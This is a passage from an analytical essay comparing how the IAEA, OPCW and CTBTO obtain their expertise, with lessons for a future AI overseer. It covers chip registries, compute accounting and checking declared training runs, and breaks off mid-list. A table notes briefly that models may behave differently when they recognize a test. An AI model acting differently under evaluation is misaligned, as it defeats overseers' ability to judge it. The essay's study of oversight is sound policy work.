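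This does little to support the claim that an overseer needs its own frontier research. The American intelligence services made the same mistake even though they could consult the best weapons laboratories in the world. A laboratory at the frontier of enrichment research in the 1980s would have been working on lasers and advanced centrifuges, and might have been even quicker to dismiss calutrons as obsolete. Broad contact with working scientists would have helped more. According to Gsponer and Hurni's *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, Iraq's interest in the technology came to light in 1979 at CERN, where people used large magnets and particle beams every day, but the hint led to no inspection.

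#### How the 1991 teams found the calutrons

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programs and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. The first team of 35 left for Baghdad on 14 May 1991. At Tarmiya, north of the city, they noticed a huge supply of electricity and many identical power cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers. The inspectors could photograph what they saw, but they could not explain it.

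Veterans of the wartime American calutron program then studied the photographs, according to Thorne. Aerial pictures also showed Iraqis digging up and removing large discs, which were magnets, near Tuwaitha, and a defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. A second team tracked the magnets to a military camp and waited three days for permission to enter, but by then the camp was empty. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. Guards stopped them at the gate, but two inspectors on a water tower saw a convoy leaving at the back. Colleagues drove round to photograph it, and some came under fire. On 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first team had set out, Iraq declared its enrichment programs.

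The inspectors who noticed the cabinets did not need frontier knowledge. Interpreting the cabinets required people who had once built calutrons, and the agency could borrow such people within weeks. Jay Davis, who served on two of the teams, was an accelerator specialist from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. For a decade the agency had lacked permission to look, and the mistaken beliefs about calutrons help explain why nobody asked for it.

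Iraq's other evasions support the same conclusion. Iraq secretly made about six grams of plutonium, half of it in a fuel bundle meant for display and half in fuel that the agency had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Closer accounting might have caught that. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* reports that Iraq also started a crash program to turn its safeguarded highly enriched uranium into a weapon after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Inspectors knew about this uranium, but because their visits were six months apart, they could still have arrived too late.

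The agency did not discover Iraq's program in time on its own. When bombing stopped the work, eight separators were running at Tarmiya in a hall designed for 70, and they had produced only about 600 grams of slightly enriched uranium. At full capacity, the plant could have made enough for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for its first bomb. Without the war, inspectors might well have kept visiting their quarter of Tuwaitha until Iraq had a bomb.

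### What the Additional Protocol changed

The agency's board reaffirmed in 1992 that it could demand special inspections, but North Korea refused one the next year. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states may sign in addition to their safeguards agreements. It requires them to describe every building on a nuclear site, and to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of sensitive equipment even where no nuclear material is present.

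Inspectors can check these declarations through "complementary access", usually on 24 hours' notice and sometimes on as little as two. They used it 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. With this power, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door during an ordinary visit. Two hours would not have been enough to hide a finished Iraqi magnet, which was about 5.5 meters across and weighed more than 50 tons.

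Tarmiya would have been harder even with the protocol, because Iraq had not declared it as a nuclear site and inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about it. The agency now looks for such reasons by searching trade data and published research, accepting information from governments, and buying commercial satellite images, more than 2,800 of them in 2025. It still has to recognize that a building with its own large substation might be an enrichment plant, so it needs analysts with broad technical knowledge as well as the right to visit.

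The protocol is voluntary, and 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had it in force in June 2025. For 75 states, the agency has drawn what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. Evaluations continue for another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Thirteen states with little or no declared material had outdated agreements that suspend the agency's right to verify anything, and it no longer draws any conclusion about them. None of these gaps is due to a lack of scientific expertise at the agency.

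### A sample from Turquzabad

Environmental sampling, which the agency adopted after Iraq, shows how it combines borrowed and in-house expertise. In February 2019 inspectors used complementary access to visit a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, that Iran had not declared as a nuclear site. They took swipes by wiping surfaces with squares of clean cotton cloth.

The method works because handling uranium releases dust that is very hard to remove completely. To avoid bringing in dust from elsewhere, inspectors use kits from a clean laboratory, wear fresh gloves and seal each cloth in two bags. Seibersdorf screens the cloths for radioactivity and sends them out under code numbers, so the receiving laboratories do not know which country the cloths come from. More than one laboratory normally analyzes cloths from the same place, and the agency keeps some in reserve.

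The analysts then look for single particles. A particle a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs a few trillionths of a gram but contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 90 million are uranium-235, which is enough for a mass spectrometer to count. The proportions of the isotopes show whether anyone has enriched the uranium. Some laboratories are also learning to date particles. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium, so the amount of thorium indicates when somebody last purified the material.

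Staff in Vienna compare the results with what the state has declared. At Turquzabad the particles came from processed uranium, and Iran had declared no such material there. The agency found similar particles at two more undeclared places, Varamin and Marivan, which it visited in 2020. According to the IAEA's record of his statement, director general Rafael Grossi told the board in 2025 that the agency had been asking Iran about all three places ever since. In May of that year, the agency concluded that Turquzabad, Varamin and another site, Lavisan-Shian, had been part of a structured and undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had not given technically credible explanations, according to a summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

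More than six years passed between the first swipe sample and that conclusion, though laboratory analysis takes months at most. Most of the delay came from waiting for answers the agency could not force Iran to give.

### When inspectors need to know about bombs

Inspectors can learn little from dust on a cloth about whether a country has designed a weapon. Somebody has to read drawings, identify test equipment and judge whether an experiment with explosives has an innocent purpose. The NPT makes this awkward for an international staff, because Article I forbids the five nuclear-armed members to help any other state make nuclear weapons and Article II forbids the others to accept such help. An American who explained a bomb design to a colleague from a country without the bomb might break the treaty, even if the explanation was meant to help with an inspection.

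The agency keeps such information among people from states that already have it. When Libya gave up its weapons program, the agency sealed the bomb drawings, which went to the United States in January 2004. For inspections in Iraq, the five nuclear-armed states nominated the weapons specialists who joined the teams at the request of the agency or the UN.

These specialists were useful. In September 1991 inspectors seized documents from buildings in Baghdad and spent four days in a parking lot because Iraqi officials would not let them take the documents away. One progress report described calculations for an implosion bomb and work on a polonium-beryllium initiator, which releases neutrons to start the chain reaction at the right instant. The next team included weapons experts who went back repeatedly to suspected test sites, some of them on ordinary military explosives ranges. According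 to Thorne, each visit made them more certain that Iraq had meant to test parts of a nuclear weapon there. An expert in fuel accounting would have struggled to tell such a site from a normal range. The IAEA later reported to the UN that by the time it withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, it had a coherent picture of the weapons program and had dismantled it.

South Africa was a much easier case because its government wanted inspectors to succeed. It had built six simple gun-type bombs, taken them apart, and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program only in March 1993 and invited the agency to check. The agency added weapons specialists from nuclear-armed states to its team, and they examined what remained of the program and its records. Accounting experts used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much bomb material it could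 have made. Their estimate was consistent with what South Africa had declared. Inspectors also watched workers fill in two nuclear test shafts that the government had dug in the Kalahari Desert. The agency needed no weapons research of its own for this work because it was studying a bomb program that others had already finished.

In Iran, inspectors had to reconstruct weapons work from documents, many of them supplied by other governments. The agency published its evidence in 2011, including evidence of work on detonators and neutron sources. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and continued some activities afterward, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Iran called much of the evidence fabricated. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who had led the agency's inspections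 in Iraq, publicly doubted the agency's claim about a chamber for explosives tests. Even people with first-hand experience of weapons could disagree about the same evidence. A laboratory in Vienna might have tested some of the technical claims, but it could not have shown whether a document was genuine.

### Iran since the bombing

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to any of the sites that were hit. Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of a new war, and that around the start of June it resumed inspections only at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). An interim accord between Iran and the United States that month seemed to promise more inspections. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi said the accord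 required them, two days after an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to allow them.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Bushehr was still the only site open to inspectors by November. The agency cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 60 percent. That amount contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

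The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that they have never seen the plant and do not know whether it holds nuclear material. Grossi has said that inspectors' first job on returning would be to check whether the seals are intact and whether any material is missing. Any trained inspector could do that within hours of being let in.

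Equipment can make up for missing access only if a state let the agency install it beforehand and it keeps working. In Ukraine, cameras and sensors that send data to Vienna have helped the agency keep track of material at sites that the war made hard for inspectors to reach. The agency drew its basic safeguards conclusion for Ukraine in 2025, though not the broader one. It has no such data from the bombed sites in Iran.

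### The costs of borrowing

An agency that borrows its expertise depends on the lenders' goodwill, and sometimes on their money. The United States and China account for 45 percent of the IAEA's annual budget, or roughly $250 million, and have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 Grossi warned that without significant payments soon, the agency could not meet its legal obligations. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* allows no increase, even for inflation. The safeguards equipment alone cost €259 million, and the safeguards department expects that replacing it from the late 2020s will require more money than governments have contributed in the past. Running a frontier laboratory as well would increase this dependence.

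Borrowing experts from governments also invites suspicion, because a state under inspection cannot be sure that an expert on loan is not also working for the government that sent them. *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025) reproduces Iran's official answer to the agency's 2025 assessment, which begins its list of points by accusing Britain, France, Germany and the United States of repeated violations. The suspicion sometimes has a basis. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission that worked beside the agency in Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

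But the agency has also contradicted the United States, the most powerful of the countries that lend it expertise. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for centrifuges. The agency was right on both points, but the United States, which had relied on the uranium and centrifuge claims, still invaded Iraq two weeks later. The agency's own staff had found obvious errors in the documents, and outside centrifuge specialists had helped it assess the tubes. It reached an independent judgment even though much of its expertise came from outside.

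The loss of experienced people is harder to offset. An inspector who leaves after seven years has spent half a year on the introductory course alone, and takes away knowledge of particular plants and officials that no file fully records. In 2024 the agency started a program to widen recruitment by seeking outside money for up to 20 junior technical posts. Old skills can also disappear from the countries that lend experts to the agency. Veterans of the wartime calutrons were still available in 1991, but the agency could not have called on them if it had faced the same puzzle thirty years later.

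Finally, the states that lend experts to the IAEA have seldom had to lend them for inspections of their own weapons programs. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT accept safeguards only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer, and their experts did their most sensitive work for the agency in countries that those five governments wanted to disarm. The agency has never asked American designers to help it inspect Los Alamos. An AI overseer that borrowed its experts from frontier labs would face a conflict of interest from its first day, because it would be inspecting the labs that lent them.

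## Expertise in the chemical weapons and test-ban organizations

Two other treaty organizations police weapons that their own staffs do not develop. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, watches for nuclear explosions. Each has a permanent expert staff, called a technical secretariat, with about 500 people at the OPCW and 300 at the CTBTO. Like the IAEA, both get much of their expertise from outside. They need different kinds of knowledge, because the seismic waves from a nuclear test can be detected on several continents, while a few grams of a new poison may go unnoticed until somebody falls ill.

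### What OPCW inspectors look for

The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if somebody intends to harm people with it, even a chemical invented after the treaty was written. Intentions are hard to inspect, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few known uses except as weapons or ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have industrial uses.

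Each member government declares any chemical weapons it has, its old weapons plants, and the sites that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. It also declares many factories that make unlisted chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine is exempt. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites and check them against the declarations. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, including 130 a year at factories making unlisted chemicals. It expected to return to its earlier rate of 241 a year in 2026.

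Members can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW (2025) noted that no government has ever used this power or requested the treaty's formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use. The OPCW has instead looked into suspected attacks through less formal missions, including visits that a government requests on its own territory.

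When inspectors take a sample on site, their instrument separates the chemicals in it, breaks each one into charged fragments and measures their masses. Each chemical produces a characteristic pattern, which software compares with those in the OPCW's database. To protect companies' trade secrets, inspectors can set the software to show only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty. An unlisted weapon could therefore pass through the instrument unnoticed.

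The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) described a similar gap. Inspection teams could not test for unlisted toxic chemicals without sending samples to an outside laboratory. The board, a panel of 25 independent experts, considered this a weakness in detecting any return of chemical weapons.

### Laboratories that have to keep passing tests

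The OPCW's own laboratory is in its Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened near The Hague in 2023. Its chemists maintain the database and look after the inspectors' instruments, and inspectors train in the same building. For samples that might show a breach of the treaty, the OPCW relies on "designated" laboratories that member countries own and pay for. It normally sends parts of the same sample to at least two of them, along with control samples, and does not disclose which laboratories it chose.

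To be designated, a laboratory needs accreditation from a recognized body, and its last three results in the OPCW's twice-yearly proficiency tests must be three A's, or two A's and a B. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. Four of them were suspended, which means they receive no real samples. The published grades of laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania fall below the standard.

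In each test, participants receive samples and have to identify the relevant chemicals in them. They have 15 days after opening the samples to report the result, according to a scientist at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. Member laboratories also help run the tests. For the 58th, in late 2025, a South Korean defense laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers. The OPCW (2026) counted 32 laboratories from 25 countries, including those two.

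The examiners know what each sample contains, so they don't have to be better chemists than the laboratories they test. The OPCW can therefore vouch for work that its own staff might not be able to do. But these tests measure how well laboratories identify chemicals the examiners already know about, and adding a new subject takes years. The OPCW ran a second trial test on ricin, a plant poison, from August 2025 to March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). It had been preparing since 2016, with seven exercises and an earlier trial, and still had no official test.

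### The limit on staff service

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation" and normally limits professional staff to seven years, as the IAEA does. The rule can remove many experienced people at once. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms, 21 of them team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Their junior colleagues had missed much of the usual practice because the pandemic had cut the number of inspections.

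The members have gradually loosened the rule. In 2023 they conceded that the rule might limit the secretariat's ability to do its job, and they let the director-general extend up to ten people's contracts by a year at a time, for up to three years (OPCW, 2023). Former inspectors can return for up to three years if no other qualified candidate is available, but they may not fill more than a fifth of inspector posts. In March 2025 the OPCW opened up to 20 posts at a time to former staff, who could serve a second seven years, usually after a break of at least three years (OPCW, 2025). The members will review that change in 2027.

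These exceptions will help for a while, but experience with actual chemical weapons is also disappearing because, in July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Until then, inspectors had spent years watching workers destroy shells and bulk agent, which taught them what such weapons look like and how people handle them. Recruits who joined later mostly inspect ordinary chemical plants. Keeping veterans longer delays the loss, and training with the designated laboratories can replace part of what they knew. Research on new agents would give the OPCW other skills, such as making and identifying poisons, but it would not teach an inspector how to search a factory.

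### What the OPCW knew about Novichoks

The Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. In *The Skripal case*, McLeish reports that Western defense officials speculated that the Soviet Union wanted agents that would evade Western detectors and be easier to hide inside commercial industry. Developing such a weapon is a direct attempt to get around a list of known chemicals.

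The public first heard of the program in 1991 and 1992 from newspaper articles, including one by Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in it. Western governments soon knew more. *German intelligence got Novichok sample in 1990s* (Pearson, 2018) reports that, according to German media, a Russian scientist offered a sample to German intelligence in return for asylum. A Swedish laboratory analyzed it, and Germany shared the findings with its closest allies, including the United States and Britain. Some countries then made small amounts to develop countermeasures.

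Diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty at about this time. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments kept Novichoks out of the talks because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of nerve agent. The treaty therefore opened for signature in 1993 with no Novichoks on its lists. It still banned them as weapons, but governments did not have to declare work on them as they would for a listed chemical.

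Mirzayanov published what he said were the chemical structures of the Novichok agents in a book dated 2008. The next year the US State Department instructed its diplomats to avoid discussing the book, according to a cable that WikiLeaks later released. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board took up the subject in 2011 and reported in 2012 that it had too little peer-reviewed information to assess whether the agents existed or what their properties were. By then several governments had known about the agents for well over a decade.

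*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces the little evidence that appeared in the next few years. In 2016 scientists at one of the OPCW's designated laboratories published measurements of a substance they called a Novichok, having made only enough of it to measure. Nobody could independently confirm that it was one, and other publications gave conflicting structures.

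### Salisbury and the change to the lists

On 4 March 2018, in the English city of Salisbury, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected, his daughter, and a police officer. Scientists at the British defense laboratory at Porton Down identified it as a Novichok. Prosecutors charged two Russians whom the prime minister described as military intelligence officers. Russia denied any involvement. In June a man in nearby Amesbury and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, came into contact with the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle, and Sturgess died.

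At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected its own samples in Salisbury from 21 to 23 March. On 12 April the OPCW announced that its designated laboratories had confirmed the British findings and that the chemical was very pure. The laboratories had used existing procedures, according to an OPCW statement quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). Experienced chemists had identified the agent even though it was not listed. However, they were checking Porton Down's answer, which is easier than starting from nothing.

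The OPCW's precautions soon helped it answer an accusation. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical agent, and its precursor in the samples. The director-general explained that the precursor had come from a control sample that the OPCW had included to check the laboratories' work. An organization with a single laboratory of its own would have found the accusation harder to answer, because it could not have pointed to matching results from laboratories in several countries.

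In May the director-general asked members for information on new nerve agents. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent scientific papers and patents that were already public. The advisory board reported in July that it still could not verify the claims in the literature. It urged governments to share what they knew in ways that would not help anyone make the agents, and suggested considering changes to the lists.

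Only a member government can propose such a change. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal in November. Kelle estimates that the Western proposal covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules in two broad families. Russia's proposal covered seven molecules from the same families, but added other groups of chemicals. With a broad entry, inspectors need not know every dangerous variant in advance, but the entry may also cover substances that are not very toxic. In November 2019 the members adopted the Western proposal and most of the Russian one by consensus. These changes, the first ever made to the lists, took effect in June 2020, more than 25 years after Western governments learned of the agents.

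Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW took samples at Germany's request, and analysis showed a nerve agent that combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on any list.

### Would research of its own have helped?

An OPCW with a research program could have made tiny amounts of the chemicals in Mirzayanov's book, measured their toxicity and recorded their patterns for the database. The board complained in 2012 that nobody had published such data, and several national laboratories had shown that the work was possible. Doctors and emergency workers might then have had better advice before 2018. Inspectors could also have had the data years earlier, since the OPCW's governing council did not approve database entries for the newly listed chemicals until March 2021. This is fairly good evidence that an overseer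 benefits from being able to make and test suspected weapons on a small scale.

It does not show that the OPCW needed to be at the forefront of nerve agent research. Mirzayanov had already published the structures, and a competent laboratory could have studied them without inventing anything. The research would probably have shown that some were highly toxic, but it could not have shown which ones Soviet chemists had made. Publishing the results might also have helped someone else make the agents.

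Governments could have given the OPCW much of this information in the 1990s, as they gave the IAEA information about neptunium, but they treated Novichoks as an intelligence secret. The expertise existed within the OPCW's own network, but even an excellent laboratory does not help an overseer if its owners withhold what they know. Costanzi and Koblentz place the development of Novichoks at a branch of the State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology, and one of Russia's two designated laboratories now belongs to that institute.

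Listing the agents earlier would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack either. The lists require governments to declare their activities, and a government that denies having an agent will not declare it. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the center at Shikhany where chemists had developed the agents. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members do not have to declare places they have already dismantled.

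The Navalny case is better evidence for a standing research program, because the poison was a variation on chemicals the OPCW already knew about. Its chemists could have looked for dangerous variants of the listed agents and warned members about any the list left out. But Costanzi and Koblentz, two university researchers using public sources, had warned four months before the poisoning that the new entries left out related agents. The OPCW could have acted on such a warning without a frontier laboratory, if a member government was willing to propose changing the list.

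### How the test-ban network detects an explosion

The CTBTO does the kind of remote detection that Oppenheimer wanted the atomic agency to study. Its network will eventually have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. By 30 June 2025, it had installed 301 of the stations and certified 292 of them, according to CTBTO (2025). The stations use four methods, each suited to different places or evidence.

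The full network has 170 **seismic stations**, which record waves in the ground. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so more of the energy goes into shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also estimate the depth, since an event 50 kilometers down is far deeper than anyone has drilled and so can't be a test. They need arrival times from several stations to work out an event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. Some stations average the signals from an array of seismometers to reduce random noise. With 25 instruments, the noise falls by a factor of √25, or five.

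**Hydroacoustic stations** record sound in the sea. In much of the ocean, sound travels slowest about a kilometer down. Sound waves bend back toward that layer and can cross an ocean with little loss, so eleven stations are enough for the world's oceans. In November 2017, two of them recorded a sound that helped searchers look for a missing Argentine submarine.

Infrasound stations use sensitive pressure gauges to detect sound too low in pitch for people to hear. An explosion in the atmosphere produces a lot of it. Each of the 60 planned stations has several gauges some distance apart, and the order in which the wave reaches them shows the direction it came from.

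**Radionuclide stations** monitor the air for radioactive material, and only they can show that an explosion was nuclear. Most of the 80 stations draw air through a filter for a day and later measure the radiation from the particles caught on it. Half will also test for radioactive xenon, a gas that does not react with rock and can leak from an underground test. Producers of medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so analysts compare several xenon isotopes and use weather models to trace the air backward.

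All the data goes to an international data center in Vienna. Computers produce a first list of events within hours, and analysts correct it. The center sends its results and the raw data to member governments, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that distrusts the center's analysts can have its own scientists repeat the work.

### North Korea's six tests

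The network has detected every test that North Korea has announced:

| Date | Magnitude | Radioactive evidence from the network |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Xenon in northern Canada two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Xenon in Japan 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | Nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Nothing conclusive |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | Nothing conclusive |

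Twenty-two of the network's seismic stations recorded the first test, well before the network was complete, and 94 recorded the third. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude. One common formula for hard rock is *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons of TNT. It gives about a third of a kiloton for the 2006 test and about 160 kilotons for the 2017 test. The estimate depends heavily on the rock and the depth of the explosion, and published estimates for 2017 ranged from about 50 to 250 kilotons.

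Analysts can connect a late detection of xenon to a particular explosion by comparing two isotopes that decay at different rates. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity in about five days and xenon-131m in about twelve, so after 55 days decay alone leaves roughly one part in 1,400 of the first and one part in 25 of the second. The proportions measured in Japan in 2013 fitted an explosion on the date of that year's North Korean test. For the other four tests from 2009 on, governments had to rely on the seismic evidence, the location and North Korea's own announcements.

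### Who improves the methods

Outside scientists designed much of the system before the CTBTO existed. A group of government experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976 and rehearsed worldwide data exchanges for two decades. Outsiders have kept improving it. Surface waves from the early North Korean tests were unusually strong for explosions, which made the data center's standard method for screening out earthquakes less reliable. Seismologists at Blacknest, part of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, developed a better method, which the center adopted. A group led by computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a program that calculates which set of events would best explain all the signals. In trials, it missed about 60 percent fewer events than the center's existing software.

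The CTBTO makes this easier by opening selected data to researchers, who use it to study whales and the climate as well as explosions. More than 2,000 people attended its science conference in September 2025, according to the CTBTO's *年度报告* (2026), the Chinese edition of its annual report. Scientists have their own reasons to work on this data, much as the 1946 consultants hoped they would with atomic energy. The secretariat runs a network that no university could afford and tests new methods on the real events it constantly records.

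The CTBTO's methods also depend on past nuclear tests. Countries carried out more than 2,000 of them between 1945 and 1996, and seismologists used the records to work out how seismic magnitude relates to yield. The CTBTO inherited that knowledge, so it has not had to conduct its own tests.

### A network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996, and 187 states have signed it, but it is still not in force. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to the CTBTO: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

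The CTBTO is therefore still formally a preparatory commission with a provisional secretariat. It can run the stations and share the data, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site. The treaty would allow such an inspection, over an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved. Countries have supported the network anyway. In April 2026 the CTBTO reported in a headline that the United States, which has never ratified the treaty, was close to completing its share with an infrasound station in Antarctica.

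The missing inspections matter most for small explosions. A country can muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which may reduce the seismic signal about seventyfold. A one-kiloton explosion would then register like an explosion of about 14 tons. American scientists proposed this method in 1959, and the United States tried it with a small nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966. In this case, weapons research helped detection by showing how a country might cheat.

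In February 2026 the US government accused China of carrying out a small secret test on 22 June 2020 and using this method to hide it. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO's secretariat, replied that the network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but that it could detect only explosions of about 500 tons and above. His reply therefore ruled out neither government's account. More seismometers near the site might lower that limit, but knowing how to design a better bomb would not.

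### Leading in detection and leading in the technology

The CTBTO can lead in detection science without leading in weapons because the treaty bans an event that releases energy and usually some radioactive material. Even a new bomb design breaks the ban only if it is exploded. Analysts therefore need to understand rock, air, water and the ways people might hide an explosion, but not what is inside the bomb. A country that improved its warheads with computer simulations, or with experiments too small to start a chain reaction, would not break the ban, and the network would have nothing to record.

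The chemical weapons treaty bans chemicals based on their intended use. A chemist can alter a molecule until it no longer matches the treaty's list, and a small laboratory emits no signal that a distant station could detect. The OPCW therefore needs people who know chemical weapons well enough to recognize a new one. It relies mainly on national defense laboratories for this expertise. An AI overseer's need for research would similarly depend on whether dangerous work leaves signs that outsiders can measure.

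Even some chemical weapons can be detected by an effect they share. All nerve agents, including Novichoks, block the same enzyme in the body, so a blood test can show that someone has absorbed one before anyone knows which. Testing for this effect reduces how much the OPCW has to know in advance. But the test works only after someone has been exposed, and it would miss a poison that harmed the body in some other way.

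## How much AI inspectors would need to know

The 1946 consultants wanted inspectors to know at least as much as the people they inspected. Applied strictly to AI, that standard would require the overseer to have its own frontier laboratory. Whether it needs one depends on what its inspectors have to do. They can count chips using a list of serial numbers, but they must understand a new training method to decide whether it has made an old rule useless.

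| Task | What the inspector has to know | How much frontier research would help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centers | Power supply, construction, satellite images, the chip trade | Hardly at all |
| Counting chips | Chip types and performance, registries, signs of tampering | Hardly at all |
| Checking how much compute a training run used | How training works, how efficiently good engineers use chips, computer security | A little |
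| Judging whether a model is dangerous | How to draw out a model's abilities, and how models behave when they recognize a test | Some, though access to the model matters more |
| Revising the rules when methods change | Which methods labs use now, and how fast they are improving | A lot, unless labs disclose their results |

### Finding data centers and counting chips

The largest training runs need buildings that are hard to hide. Belfield projects that a frontier run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Satellites can photograph a site of that size and detect its heat. Smaller clusters are harder to spot. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 chips draw about 15 megawatts, no more than a large factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns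 that a government could also hide a data center underground or under water.

They therefore suggest tracking the chips as well as looking for the buildings. An overseer would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Belfield would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record it in a registry. The sample can be small. Suppose a country has registered two million chips and secretly moved one percent of them, or 20,000, to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The inspectors need to know how to recognize a genuine chip, but not how to train a model.

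A registry can't help inspectors find chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues note that chips already in use would be a challenge, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. A country with its own chip factories could also leave some of their output unregistered. Intelligence agencies and customs officers could help with both problems, but an AI laboratory could do little about either.

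The main case for treating compute as the counterpart of nuclear fuel is that chips are specialized, physical and countable, so a limit on compute follows Oppenheimer's rule of controlling material and leaving thought free. Baker and colleagues compared compute with other things an overseer might track. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to track easily.

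But chips keep no lasting trace of what they have done. Dust from a warehouse near Tehran revealed nuclear work done many years earlier, whereas an inspector who examines a chip after a forbidden training run may find nothing unusual. The overseer therefore has to collect evidence while the chips are running or make labs keep records that it can check later.

### How to check a declared training run

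Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the lab did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the lab's known chips did anything else, and whether there are undeclared chips. A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a lab declares a 90-day training run on 20,000 chips. The resulting model has 500 billion parameters, or individual weights, and the lab trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. An overseer could check the run in six steps:

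1. The lab submits its training code, its data, the finished weights and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. All of this goes into a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The overseer supplies and guards the machines, while the lab controls what information leaves them, perhaps only a yes or no.
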